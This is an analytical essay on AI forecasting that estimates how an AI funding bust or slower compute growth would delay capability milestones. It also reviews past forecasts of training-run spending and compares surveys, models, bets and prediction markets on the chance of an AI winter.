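The model of Whitfill and colleagues can also be applied to a complete stop in compute growth. About half of the growth in the time horizon comes directly from larger training runs, and that half would disappear at once. The rest comes from better algorithms and would fade gradually, at a speed that depends on how fast algorithmic progress adjusts to a new rate of compute growth. If the half-life of that adjustment is eight months, the rate of algorithmic progress would fall by about half after one year and by about two-thirds after two. The time horizon would then take about four years to grow from 27 hours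 to 167 hours, and more than forty years to grow from 27 hours to 2,000. With a half-life of 16 months, it would take about two and a half years to reach 167 hours and twelve years to reach 2,000.

A temporary stop would delay progress much less. If compute stayed flat for two years and then resumed its old growth, the model implies that the time horizon would end up about two years behind its old path. The length of a bust therefore matters at least as much as its depth.

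### Limits that money can't remove quickly

Compute growth may slow even if investors remain enthusiastic, because larger investments take longer to build. Epoch AI estimates these lead times by the size of a laboratory's investment in compute:

| Investment | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About six months |
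| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Significantly upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new cutting-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

A developer that rents chips can try a small increase in computing power, see whether it works, and try a bigger one within months. When the increase costs $10 billion or more, the developer has to commit to it two or three years before the computers are ready. If investors want to see results at one scale before they pay for the next, each step takes at least that long. Developers can move faster only by ordering the next data centre before they know whether the current one was worth building.

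Because of these lead times, if investors cancelled new chip factories in 2027, chip supply might not fall short of earlier plans until 2031.

A forecaster who already expects construction to slow compute growth around 2030 should measure the effect of a funding bust against that slower path. In the extreme case, a bust that cancelled only projects that builders couldn't have finished on time would cause no extra delay.

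### Does the faster doubling fit the model?

The doubling time of the time horizon has shortened from its long-run average of about seven months. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest figure is 3.6 months (about 110 days), nearly twice as fast as the long-run average. If growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute, compute should have been growing about tenfold a year instead of threefold.

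There is little sign that AI progress is slowing. METR investigated the pace of research at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change.

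Experimental compute could have grown faster instead. But if training compute kept growing threefold a year, in the model experimental compute would have to grow nearly thirtyfold a year to double the time horizon's growth rate. A company might manage this by moving chips between projects, but not for long.

The time horizon might be a misleading measure, since a tenfold increase is easier at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This should have made horizons grow unusually fast while the best systems were below half an hour, but the latest acceleration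 came after they had passed an hour, so it is probably real.

Developers also greatly expanded reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system tries tasks and gets a reward for success. Moving compute into a neglected method can bring large gains, but they shrink once the method uses much of the budget. If this expansion explains most of the acceleration, the doubling time should lengthen again.

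Whichever explanation is right, proportionality no longer looks exact, so it is safer to treat the delays in the worked example as what would happen if compute were the only important input.

### Could AI researchers replace missing compute?

AI systems now write code, run experiments and suggest ideas. If they can do enough of this work, research might continue at its current pace even with slower growth in compute. According to Lorica, METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic to AI assistance.

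That figure is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when the analysis included models from other companies.

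If the estimate is roughly right, each researcher must be getting a lot of help. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, because training compute also contributes. If research labour and experimental compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, and compute doesn't change, labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or about four to nine times. Each new improvement also becomes harder to find, which raises the figure to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff have informally estimated a twelvefold gain.

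The most direct reply is that experiments need compute. A researcher who has ten times as many ideas but no more chips can't find out which ones work. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses an equation in which software progress depends on both inputs:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and some of the acceleration then comes from that extra compute. After accounting for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

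Under the same equation, if a funding cut halved a company's R&D compute but left its labour unchanged, software progress would slow by about 27%. But AI systems that do research also run on chips. If the cut halved their work too, progress would slow by up to 50%.

An appendix by Whitfill and colleagues allows for labour in a similar way. With L for research labour and the values they cite for OpenAI, their formula becomes

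g(Y) = γ × [1.31 × g(compute) + 0.64 × g(L)]

Assuming staff grows by 60% a year, they calculate that halving compute growth would reduce growth in the time horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%. They didn't count AI systems as labour, but the formula can be used to estimate how much labour those systems would have to supply. If compute had been growing threefold a year and that growth halved, total research labour would have to grow about fivefold a year to keep the time horizon on its old path. If compute stopped growing, labour would have to grow about fifteenfold a year.

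A tenfold gain like the one Cotra describes could offset halved compute growth for more than a year. To offset it for longer, AI systems would have to multiply research labour again every year. That is possible if better systems quickly become better researchers, but the evidence for this so far covers only a short period.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also takes a middle position. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra research labour barely helps. But the pace of progress could still reach a limit at several times today's. Some algorithms may also work only in very large training runs, so researchers without the money for such runs might never discover them.

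METR saw no clear bottleneck over the next 12 months, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic also redacted that part of the analysis. Anthropic's compute was still growing throughout the period. The evidence is good enough to reject a model in which only compute matters, but it doesn't show how fast AI systems could improve themselves if compute stayed flat or fell, because no leading developer has had flat or falling compute since AI systems became useful for research.

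Halving compute growth would probably delay a 167-hour horizon by less than the 9.5 months in the worked example. The effect on more distant milestones is much harder to judge. The delay could be small if AI research speeds itself up, but if experiments become the main constraint, it could be close to the model's estimate of about 22 months for the 2,000-hour horizon.

### Delayed capability and delayed use

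All these estimates concern what AI systems can do in tests, and a bust would affect their use differently. A developer short of cash has a reason to move chips from research, which may not bring in money for years, to serving customers who pay now. It might postpone training a system with a 2,000-hour horizon while selling its existing systems more widely. But use could also fall, because customers cut their budgets in a recession and a developer that had been charging less than its costs might have to raise prices.

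AI systems also do much better on tests than in ordinary work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people whose times serve as the human baseline start with little background knowledge, like new employees. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimated METR horizons with data on AI performance in real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

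A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If real work followed the same trend as the tests, it would lag them by about 18 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months, and by about three years if the growth rate halved. Naam finds that the horizon for real work at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than extrapolations of the METR trend, so the true lag is probably longer. The same slowdown in compute would then set back a forecast about the economy by more than a forecast about test scores.

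## Have forecasters predicted AI spending correctly?

Forecasters have made large mistakes about AI spending in both directions. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra expected somebody to spend $1 billion on compute for a single training run by 2025, which was probably about twice the true figure. In 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests, expected the largest run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, which was probably about a tenth of the true figure. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model. The median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090, and the superforecasters' low forecast for spending growth was the biggest reason.

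### How the model turns spending into a date

Cotra's model begins with the compute needed to train a transformative system using the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew that number, so Cotra made six estimates from biology, the "biological anchors" that give the model its name. Most depend on a rough figure for the human brain of 10^15 FLOP a second. The lowest estimate is the brain's total over about 30 years of life, or 10^24 FLOP. The highest is the total for every nervous system in our ancestry, back to the first animals with neurons. Three estimates in between assume a neural network somewhat larger than the brain and range from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. They differ mainly in how long the network must act before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded. The sixth uses the amount of information in the human genome. The six estimates together span about 22 orders of magnitude.

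Cotra told the interviewer Daniel Filan that she gave the lowest of these estimates less weight because somebody would almost certainly have trained a transformative system already if it cost only $1 million. If it cost $30 billion, it might be possible to train one even though nobody had yet paid to do it.

The other half of the model is what a developer can afford. Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague, set out the arithmetic in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy:

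effective compute = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

"Effective compute" treats an improvement in algorithms as if it were extra hardware.

Cotra estimated in 2022 that a dollar would buy 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP in 2025, so $1 billion would buy 3.8 × 10^27. Suppose a transformative system needs 10^33 FLOP with 2025 algorithms, about 260,000 times as much. If software quality, FLOP per dollar and spending each double every 2.5 years, effective compute grows 2.3-fold a year and reaches 10^33 FLOP in 2040. If spending stays at $1 billion while the other two keep doubling, it reaches that level in about 2047.

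Cotra did this for the whole range of requirements. The model's probability for a given year is the share of that range that a developer could afford by then. That share is 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra's own median was 2050, and she moved it to 2040 in August 2022.

### Cotra's spending path

Spending on the largest training run had to double about every six months to reach $1 billion by 2025. Cotra thought this rate matched recent growth and that a company like Google could easily afford the cost. Enthusiasm for deep learning seemed strong enough that several companies would spend a few hundred million dollars on a run even if it earned little.

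To estimate spending up to 2040, Cotra asked how much a company could raise if it believed a transformative system was within reach. Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash. The largest technology companies were worth close to $1 trillion each, and Cotra thought one might borrow 10% to 50% of its value, or $100 billion to $500 billion. A whole project, with salaries, data and smaller experiments, might cost two to ten times as much as the compute for the final training run. That left about $100 billion for the final run in 2040, which means spending would double about every two years from 2025. The model used a doubling time of 2.5 years because Cotra expected growth to slow later.

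Cotra capped spending at about 1% of the largest country's GDP. She chose this cap after comparing it with the Manhattan Project, which took about 1.7% of one year's GDP spread over five years, and the Apollo programme, which took about 3.6% over its four peak years. In an economy of $30 trillion, the cap would be $300 billion. Once spending reached the cap, it would grow with the economy, at about 3% a year.

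This forecast is conditional on companies seeing a transformative system as a realistic prize. Spending growth on this path slows, but spending never falls.

### What the superforecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question relevant to Cotra's model. Hadshar compared their median answers with Cotra's inputs.

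| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the largest run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by the end of 2024 |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Better algorithms halve the compute needed every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that the compute is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |

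If spending doubles every 8.4 years, $35 million grows to only about $300 million by 2050. The superforecasters' figures also imply a largest run of about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, about 155 times smaller than Cotra's run for 2025. Part of that gap exists because the tournament asked for the retail price of a chip, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. Another part comes from poor data, as one team admitted that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty figures for chip prices.

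The 2090 date comes from running Cotra's model with the superforecasters' inputs and is not their own forecast. When asked directly, they gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, whereas the model with their inputs gives about 35%. Many of them would probably have rejected the model's assumptions. The 2090 date shows how much the spending forecast matters to someone who accepts the rest of the model. The spending forecast would matter far less to someone who thought a transformative system needed little compute.

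### What training runs have cost

Checking these forecasts requires a consistent definition of cost. Epoch AI counts hardware depreciation and energy use during a training run. It excludes salaries and earlier experiments, so its measure is close to what Cotra and the tournament were trying to predict. Estimates that use cloud rental prices for the same run are usually higher.

Epoch's database lists training costs of $2.1 million for GPT-3, from 2020, and $41 million for GPT-4, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). A chart of the same data in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows the record cost rising roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, to about $400 million. Bengio and colleagues give a similar figure, about $500 million, for leading runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*,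 estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on all the final runs for its released models, so the largest must have cost somewhat less.

By this measure, the superforecasters' predictions were far too low. The largest training run by the end of 2024 probably cost a few hundred million dollars. OpenAI had already spent more than their median forecast for 2024 when it trained GPT-4 in 2022, but it had not yet announced the model.

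Cotra's forecast was probably too high, but only by about a factor of two. It was further off for the early years. Cotra thought a training run of at least $20 million was quite likely by the end of 2020, and one of at least $80 million by the end of 2021. GPT-3 cost about $2 million, and GPT-4, which came after 2021, cost $40 million. However, Cotra was also counting unpublished runs, and guessed that these were already two to eight times larger than the largest published one. Outsiders can't rule out a secret $1 billion run.

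Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the same mistake despite his inside knowledge. In 2024 he predicted that training that year's leading models would cost about $1 billion, and that the next generation would cost closer to $10 billion.

Davidson assumed much lower spending in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), which estimates the chance of AGI from the amount of effort that has gone into AI. The report assumes that spending on compute will rise to $1 billion by 2036 and then stay flat. Epoch AI's trend puts the first $1 billion run in 2027, nine years earlier. Davidson and a colleague, writing about a year apart, had chosen dates for the same milestone that were 11 years apart.

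The low spending assumption had a limited effect on Davidson's result, an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson treated each percentage increase in research effort as another chance to succeed, and measured effort separately by years, researchers and compute. Compute had only 30% of the initial weight, but it still raised the estimate, because measuring effort by compute gave 15% by 2036, compared with 4% by years. With faster spending, more of those chances would have come sooner.

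### How the definition changes the verdict

Comparing Cotra's forecast with broader measures of spending could make it look much too low instead of too high. One such measure is spending on compute for all research and development, which Denain and Wu estimate was $5 billion for OpenAI in 2024, ten times what it spent on final training runs. Another is the purchase price of a computing cluster, which a company uses for many runs over several years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the hardware for the leading system will cost about $200 billion by 2030 if its price keeps growing 1.9-fold a year, which implies about $8 billion in 2025.

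| What the figure covers | Estimate | Cotra's $1 billion looks |
|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | $400–500 million | About twice too high |
| OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 | $5 billion | Five times too low |
| Hardware of the leading AI supercomputer in 2025 | About $8 billion | Eight times too low |

Only the first row tests what Cotra predicted.

Even by that measure, Cotra's path could soon be too low, because it slows sharply after 2025 and reaches only about $5 billion in 2030. The cost of the largest run has roughly doubled each year since GPT-4. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites a longer Epoch AI trend of 2.4-fold growth a year since 2016. At those rates, spending would grow from $400 million in mid-2026 to between $9 billion and $21 billion by the end of 2030. It would overtake Cotra's path by about 2029 at the lower rate, and sooner at the higher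 one.

An error in the growth rate matters more than one in the starting point, because it compounds. Over ten years, spending grows about 2.3-fold at the superforecasters' rate, 16-fold at Cotra's and about 1,000-fold if it doubles annually. No company could afford a 1,000-fold increase unless AI earned enormous sums, so today's growth rate can't simply continue either.

### Did the 2022 market fall mislead forecasters?

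Technology shares fell sharply in 2022, and start-up funding also fell. Cotra responded in the August update by calling a $1 billion training run by 2025 "a little less likely". One tournament team wrote that "the days of 'easy money' may be over" and pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google.

If these forecasters expected the downturn to hold back the largest training runs, they were wrong. American start-up funding halved between 2021 and 2023, yet in those years the cost of the most expensive known training run rose from a few million dollars to about $41 million. A handful of companies paid for the largest runs, and they could cut costs elsewhere while spending more on AI.

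The market fall changed Cotra's spending forecast only slightly, and in the right direction, since no known training run reached $1 billion by 2025. In the same update, Cotra moved the median date for transformative AI ten years earlier, so Cotra probably did not take the fall as the start of an AI winter.

The superforecasters' error is too large for the downturn to explain. Even if pessimism about the market had halved their forecast, they would otherwise have predicted $70 million, which is still less than a fifth of the likely cost.

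Teams with low forecasts usually started from the cost of recent projects and added a modest increase. One team thought that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years. Others expected that a shortage of text would limit the size of language models, or that cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset the demand for larger ones. Some suspected that researchers were spending money partly for status and would soon stop. Teams with higher forecasts looked instead at what companies could afford, as Cotra had done.

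The teams also had a good reason to distrust exponential trends. In 2018 OpenAI published an analysis in which the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every few months. One team calculated that staying on that trend would have required a training run costing $200 million to $1.5 billion in 2021. The team estimated that GPT-3 cost $4.6 million, so the extrapolation was at least 40 times too high. After seeing that trend fail, the teams gave too little weight to the possibility that spending would grow quickly again.

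The downturn may still have made these arguments more persuasive. The whole tournament took place after share prices had started to fall, so there are no earlier answers to compare with. It also closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, whose success gave companies a strong commercial reason to train larger models.

### Why algorithms caused more of the error

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's 2023 model, an updated version of Cotra's, with Epoch AI's data on what had happened. Scott Alexander extended the comparison to Cotra's original model in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He concludes that Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about the growth of spending and the price of compute, but badly underestimated progress in algorithms.

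The two models projected that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, about three times as fast. They projected that algorithms would become 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 3, which accounts for a factor of 2.3. The remaining factor of 1.3 comes from spending, chip prices and the length of training runs, which both models left out. On a logarithmic scale, underestimating algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the error.

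Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress had received less attention than any other part of the model. The estimate relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can improve more quickly on a narrow task with a clear score. Alexander cites later research in which the pace varied about tenfold between tasks and was faster on hard ones, which had more room for improvement. Even without Cotra's adjustment, a 16-month halving time would have given only a 1.7-fold gain each year.

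The superforecasters did slightly better here. Their predicted halving time of 1.6 years implies a 1.5-fold annual gain, which is closer to the real figure than Cotra's, although the tournament asked them only about image recognition.

Davidson's model gives AGI in about 2030 with Crox's updated inputs, compared with 2043 in the original. Crox also lowered the estimate of how much compute AGI would need, so faster growth does not explain the whole change.

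Alexander's favourable verdict on spending probably applies only to the years up to 2025. Cotra's inputs for later years imply that effective compute grows only 2.1 to 2.5-fold a year, well below the 3.6-fold growth in the scorecard. The slowdown in spending that Cotra expected therefore remains largely untested.

The scorecard also separates spending from algorithms too neatly, because developing better algorithms requires spending on experiments. Cotra's forecast of willingness to spend covers only the final training run, and Denain and Wu's estimates suggest that such runs used about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. If companies spent far more on experiments than Cotra expected, some of the apparent error about algorithms was an error about spending.

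Forecasts of the largest training run's cost can therefore leave out most AI spending. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure, which includes serving customers, has grown about fourfold a year. It rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Over roughly the same period, the cost of the largest training run only doubled each year. In a downturn, a company might protect its largest run by cutting experiments, so a forecast of that run's cost could be accurate even as progress in algorithms slowed.

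## How do forecasters include the chance of a winter?

Forecasters treat the risk of a funding bust differently. In the big surveys of AI researchers, respondents must assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. Modellers often assume that spending will grow more slowly after about 2030, which makes their dates later. Some writers describe a stall as one possible future without saying how likely it is, and a few forecasters give a probability that investment will collapse. If only one of two forecasters has allowed for a bust, they may name the same year and still disagree about the technology.

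### Surveys that assume no disruption

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers from the autumn of 2023. One group was asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". On that assumption, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047.

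*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that already used this wording. The survey asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and the median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2040. In 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom had used a narrower condition, "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress".

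It isn't clear whether an AI winter counts as a "major negative disruption". Science as a whole carried on through the bust of the late 1980s, so a respondent who took the words literally might exclude only events like a world war, and allow for a winter when choosing a date. Another might think the question excluded a collapse in AI funding. The 2047 date probably reflects a mix of both readings. The 2011 wording was clearer, since hardly anyone would call an AI winter a global catastrophe.

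Grace and colleagues asked other respondents, without the assumption about disruption, when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for what sounds like nearly the same event. They suggest respondents may expect major disruption to science, but also offer other explanations, such as the effect of thinking about particular jobs first.

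Disruption can't explain much of the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. The survey gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so a straight line between the two gives about 30% by 2037. For occupations, the chance by 2037 was only 10%. To explain the whole gap, disruption would have to prevent two-thirds of the successes within 14 years of the survey.

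Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half the funding, and asked the same about four other inputs. Answers varied widely, but on the whole respondents thought that all five had contributed substantially. A survey could also ask how likely a funding collapse is and what dates respondents would forecast with and without one. Readers could then combine these answers into an unconditional forecast.

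Individual forecasters also attach conditions. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. In a footnote, he excludes an international pause on AI research and catastrophes such as nuclear war. He doesn't exclude a funding bust, so his dates presumably allow for one.

The forecasters at AI Futures Project admitted in mid-2026 that they had been unclear about what their forecasts assumed. Their supporting documents implied that they had adjusted for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. They now say that their dates apply only if AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". A loss of investor confidence is not a technical limit, so the dates probably also assume no investment bust.

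### Building a slowdown into the date

If AI capability grows in proportion to compute, as Whitfill and colleagues argue, slower growth in spending delays AI milestones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures Project, applies this argument to the period after 2030. Kokotajlo estimates that the largest training run of 2020 cost $3 million to $5 million and that the cost grew about 300-fold over the next five years. Another 300-fold increase would bring the cost to about $500 billion in 2030, which technology companies couldn't afford. So if AI has not automated much of the economy by then, Kokotajlo expects "a bit of an AI winter", or at least slower progress, and AGI could take a long time to arrive.

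The $500 billion figure looks too high for 2030. At recent growth rates, the record cost of a training run, about $400 million in mid-2026, would reach $500 billion only between 2034 and 2036. But developers also pay for experiments and for serving customers, so their total budgets will reach a limit sooner than the cost of a single run would suggest. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the limit at about 2029, unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. If growth slows at that point, repeating this decade's growth in training compute would take until about 2050.

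A slowdown of this kind can leave the median date almost unchanged and still make very late dates much more likely. Suppose AGI has a 15% chance of arriving in each year from 2027, if it hasn't arrived already. The total chance passes 50% in 2031 and 80% in 2036. Suppose instead the annual chance drops to 5% after 2030 because spending has stopped growing quickly. The total still passes 50% in 2031 but doesn't reach 80% until 2049.

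The AI Futures Project's December 2025 forecasts have this lopsided shape. Eli Lifland's median was mid-2032, with a 10% chance of a date after 2085. Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. Both had many reasons for caution besides money, so the group's comparison with its previous model better shows how much the slowdown matters. Assuming slower growth in compute and staff delayed the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder by about a year, out of a total change of about five years.

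Later spending matters less to a forecaster who expects the milestone soon, because a slowdown that begins in 2030 can't delay something that happens in 2028. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and that growth then slows, from twofold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. Ten years of this slower growth would multiply compute by about 545, compared with about 14,000 at the earlier pace. The model's median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is still 2032, partly because only two or three of the slower years come before then.

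In this model, compute follows the same path in every simulation and never falls. The simulations vary how quickly new ideas become harder to find and how quickly better systems automate more of the work, but not how much companies invest. The range of dates therefore includes no chance of a bust. The model's author, Thomas Kwa, expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress "hits a wall" or somebody deliberately slows it. Kwa's description of a wall includes slower growth in compute and staff around 2030, so a reader who wants to allow for a bust has to judge how likely a wall is.

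### Scenarios without probabilities

The OECD scenarios that Bengio and colleagues cite include a drop in investment as one possible cause of a stall, but they have no probabilities attached. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* predicts that exponential growth in compute and investment will probably continue to 2030. It names a change in investor sentiment as one of the most credible reasons why growth might not continue, but it also gives no probability for that change.

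The number of scenarios in a forecast doesn't show how likely a stall is. If one of four scenarios is a stall and all four are treated as equally likely, the chance of a stall is 25%. Combining two of the faster scenarios would raise it to 33%. A drop in investment is also only one of the ways progress could stall.

Scenarios are more useful for planning, because a government can check whether a policy would still make sense after a bust without first agreeing on how likely a bust is.

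### Putting a number on it

*The Prospect of an AI Winter*, a March 2023 forum post, gave a 5% chance that annual global AI investment would fall by at least half by 2030. Its author thought demand for products like ChatGPT was strong enough to make them profitable within a year or two. One commenter put the chance of such a fall above 30% but doubted that people would call it a winter, noting that investment in internet companies collapsed after 2000 while internet use kept growing.

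The author agreed that the definition of a winter was generous, and had chosen it partly to show that a winter was unlikely even so. The author added that a 50% fall could happen and transformative AI could still arrive within five years.

The post's comparison cases show how much depends on the threshold. Corporate investment in AI fell 49% from 2014 to 2015, during the boom that followed AlexNet, but people don't usually describe that year as an AI winter. Private investment in cryptocurrency companies fell 48% from 2018 to 2019, and investment in solar energy fell 24% from 2011 to 2013. None of these falls reaches 50%, but a 45% threshold would include the first two. The post also mentions the British railway boom of the 1840s, after which share prices fell by about 60%. Share prices measure what investors thought railways were worth, so investment in new lines could have fallen by more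 or less.

A threshold by itself also ignores how long the fall lasts and how high spending was before it. A single bad year with a 50% fall would count, but ten years at 40% below the peak would not. If annual investment quadruples and then halves, research might slow down compared with the peak, but it would still have twice as much money as before the boom.

### A crash forecast that kept changing

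A writer who posts as Remmelt was much more pessimistic, and in a 2024 discussion under *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* put the chance of a crash within five years at more than 80%. A crash meant a large reduction in AI investment and a fall in the shares of AI companies, both lasting at least three months. Remmelt thought the industry could not keep investing more than $600 billion a year for little revenue and no profit at the leading AI developers.

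Remmelt raised the estimate to more than 90%, returned to 80%, and then cut it to 40% after Donald Trump won the 2024 presidential election. Remmelt had underestimated how quickly technology executives would gain influence over the American government. Remmelt also noted that investment might climb much higher before it fell, so a large reduction could look very different from one starting from the 2024 level.

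Remmelt then raised the estimate to 50% after Microsoft cancelled data-centre deals and the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that it could compete with American developers at low cost. Remmelt later raised it to 60%, because the cut to 40% now seemed an overreaction and OpenAI had not produced anything worth calling GPT-5. After listing arguments on both sides for two hours, Remmelt settled on 70% by August 2029. One reason was a possible recession. The arguments against a crash included defence contracts and the chance that researchers would find a much more efficient kind of AI.

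Some of these reasons were soon out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, for example. The forecast still has almost three years to run, so nobody can score it yet, but we can learn something from how much it changed. Suppose a forecaster is well calibrated, so that events given a 90% chance happen 90% of the time. Out of 60 forecasts at 90%, six will turn out wrong. Among those that later drop to 40%, 60% will turn out wrong. So no more than ten of the original 60, or one in six, should ever drop that far. A calibrated forecaster could have made a change this large, but Remmelt's own explanation, an overreaction to news, is more likely.

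### Bets and prediction markets

Remmelt also bet on a crash. As Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, explain, Remmelt pays Marcus $5,000 if there is no crash by the end of 2026, and Marcus pays Remmelt $25,000 if there is one. Remmelt breaks even if the chance of a crash is

5,000 / (5,000 + 25,000) ≈ 17%

The bet's odds implied that Remmelt had a 17% chance of winning. Remmelt thought the chance was about 25%, and Marcus thought it was about 4%, so both expected to make money. The odds on a bet like this show only that one side's estimate is above 17% and the other's is below it.

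Remmelt and Marcus defined a crash for their bet as at least two of the following: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or quarterly data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion at the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI had already earned $3.7 billion in 2024, so its revenue would have had to fall by more than half. Remmelt thought a crash was most likely to hit investment while customers kept paying their subscriptions, so Remmelt could have been right about the crash and still lost the bet. With less than a month to go, none of the three companies is close to its threshold, and Marcus is almost certain to win.

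Financial markets offer larger bets, but Remmelt could not know when a crash would come, and options that pay out when shares fall are expensive. Share prices therefore don't show clearly how many investors expect an eventual bust, because many may be waiting for the right moment to sell.

Prediction markets offer a more direct estimate. In April 2026, traders in a small play-money market on Manifold, *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?*, put the chance at 39%. The market would resolve as "yes" only if at least three major financial news outlets described a lasting downturn as an AI crash or something similar. A 30% fall in the shares of three leading AI companies could qualify if it lasted three months, even if those companies were still building data centres. A collapse in AI funding would not qualify if journalists blamed it mainly on a general recession.

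The forecasts also have different deadlines, so the last column of this table converts each one to an equivalent constant risk per year.

| Forecast | Event | Deadline | Chance | Approximate chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, 2023 | Annual AI investment falls by half | 2030 | 5% | Under 1% |
| Remmelt, 2025 | Investment and AI shares both fall sharply for three months | August 2029 | 70% | 24% |
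| Remmelt, for the bet | Revenue collapses at two of three companies | End of 2026 | 25% | 17% |
| Marcus, for the bet | Revenue collapses at two of three companies | End of 2026 | 4% | 3% |
| Manifold, April 2026 | News outlets report an AI crash | End of 2027 | 39% | 25% |

The highest figures are for falls in share prices and investment that need to last only three months. Such falls are much more common than lasting falls in funding, so the Manifold price doesn't contradict a low estimate for an AI winter. But different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, because Remmelt's and Marcus's estimates for the same event differed by a factor of six.

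Forecasts of the amount of investment are even less informative about the chance of a winter. On the forecasting site Metaculus, Anthony (2018) asked for predictions of an "AI winter index" for the close of 2021. The 79 forecasters predicted −0.632 and the result was −0.5, but such a score is hard to convert into the probability of a winter. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected investment in AI companies to be $634 billion in 2025 and $1.89 trillion in 2032, in 2021 dollars. That is growth of about 17% a year, but investment could crash in 2028, fully recover by 2032, and still match both forecasts.

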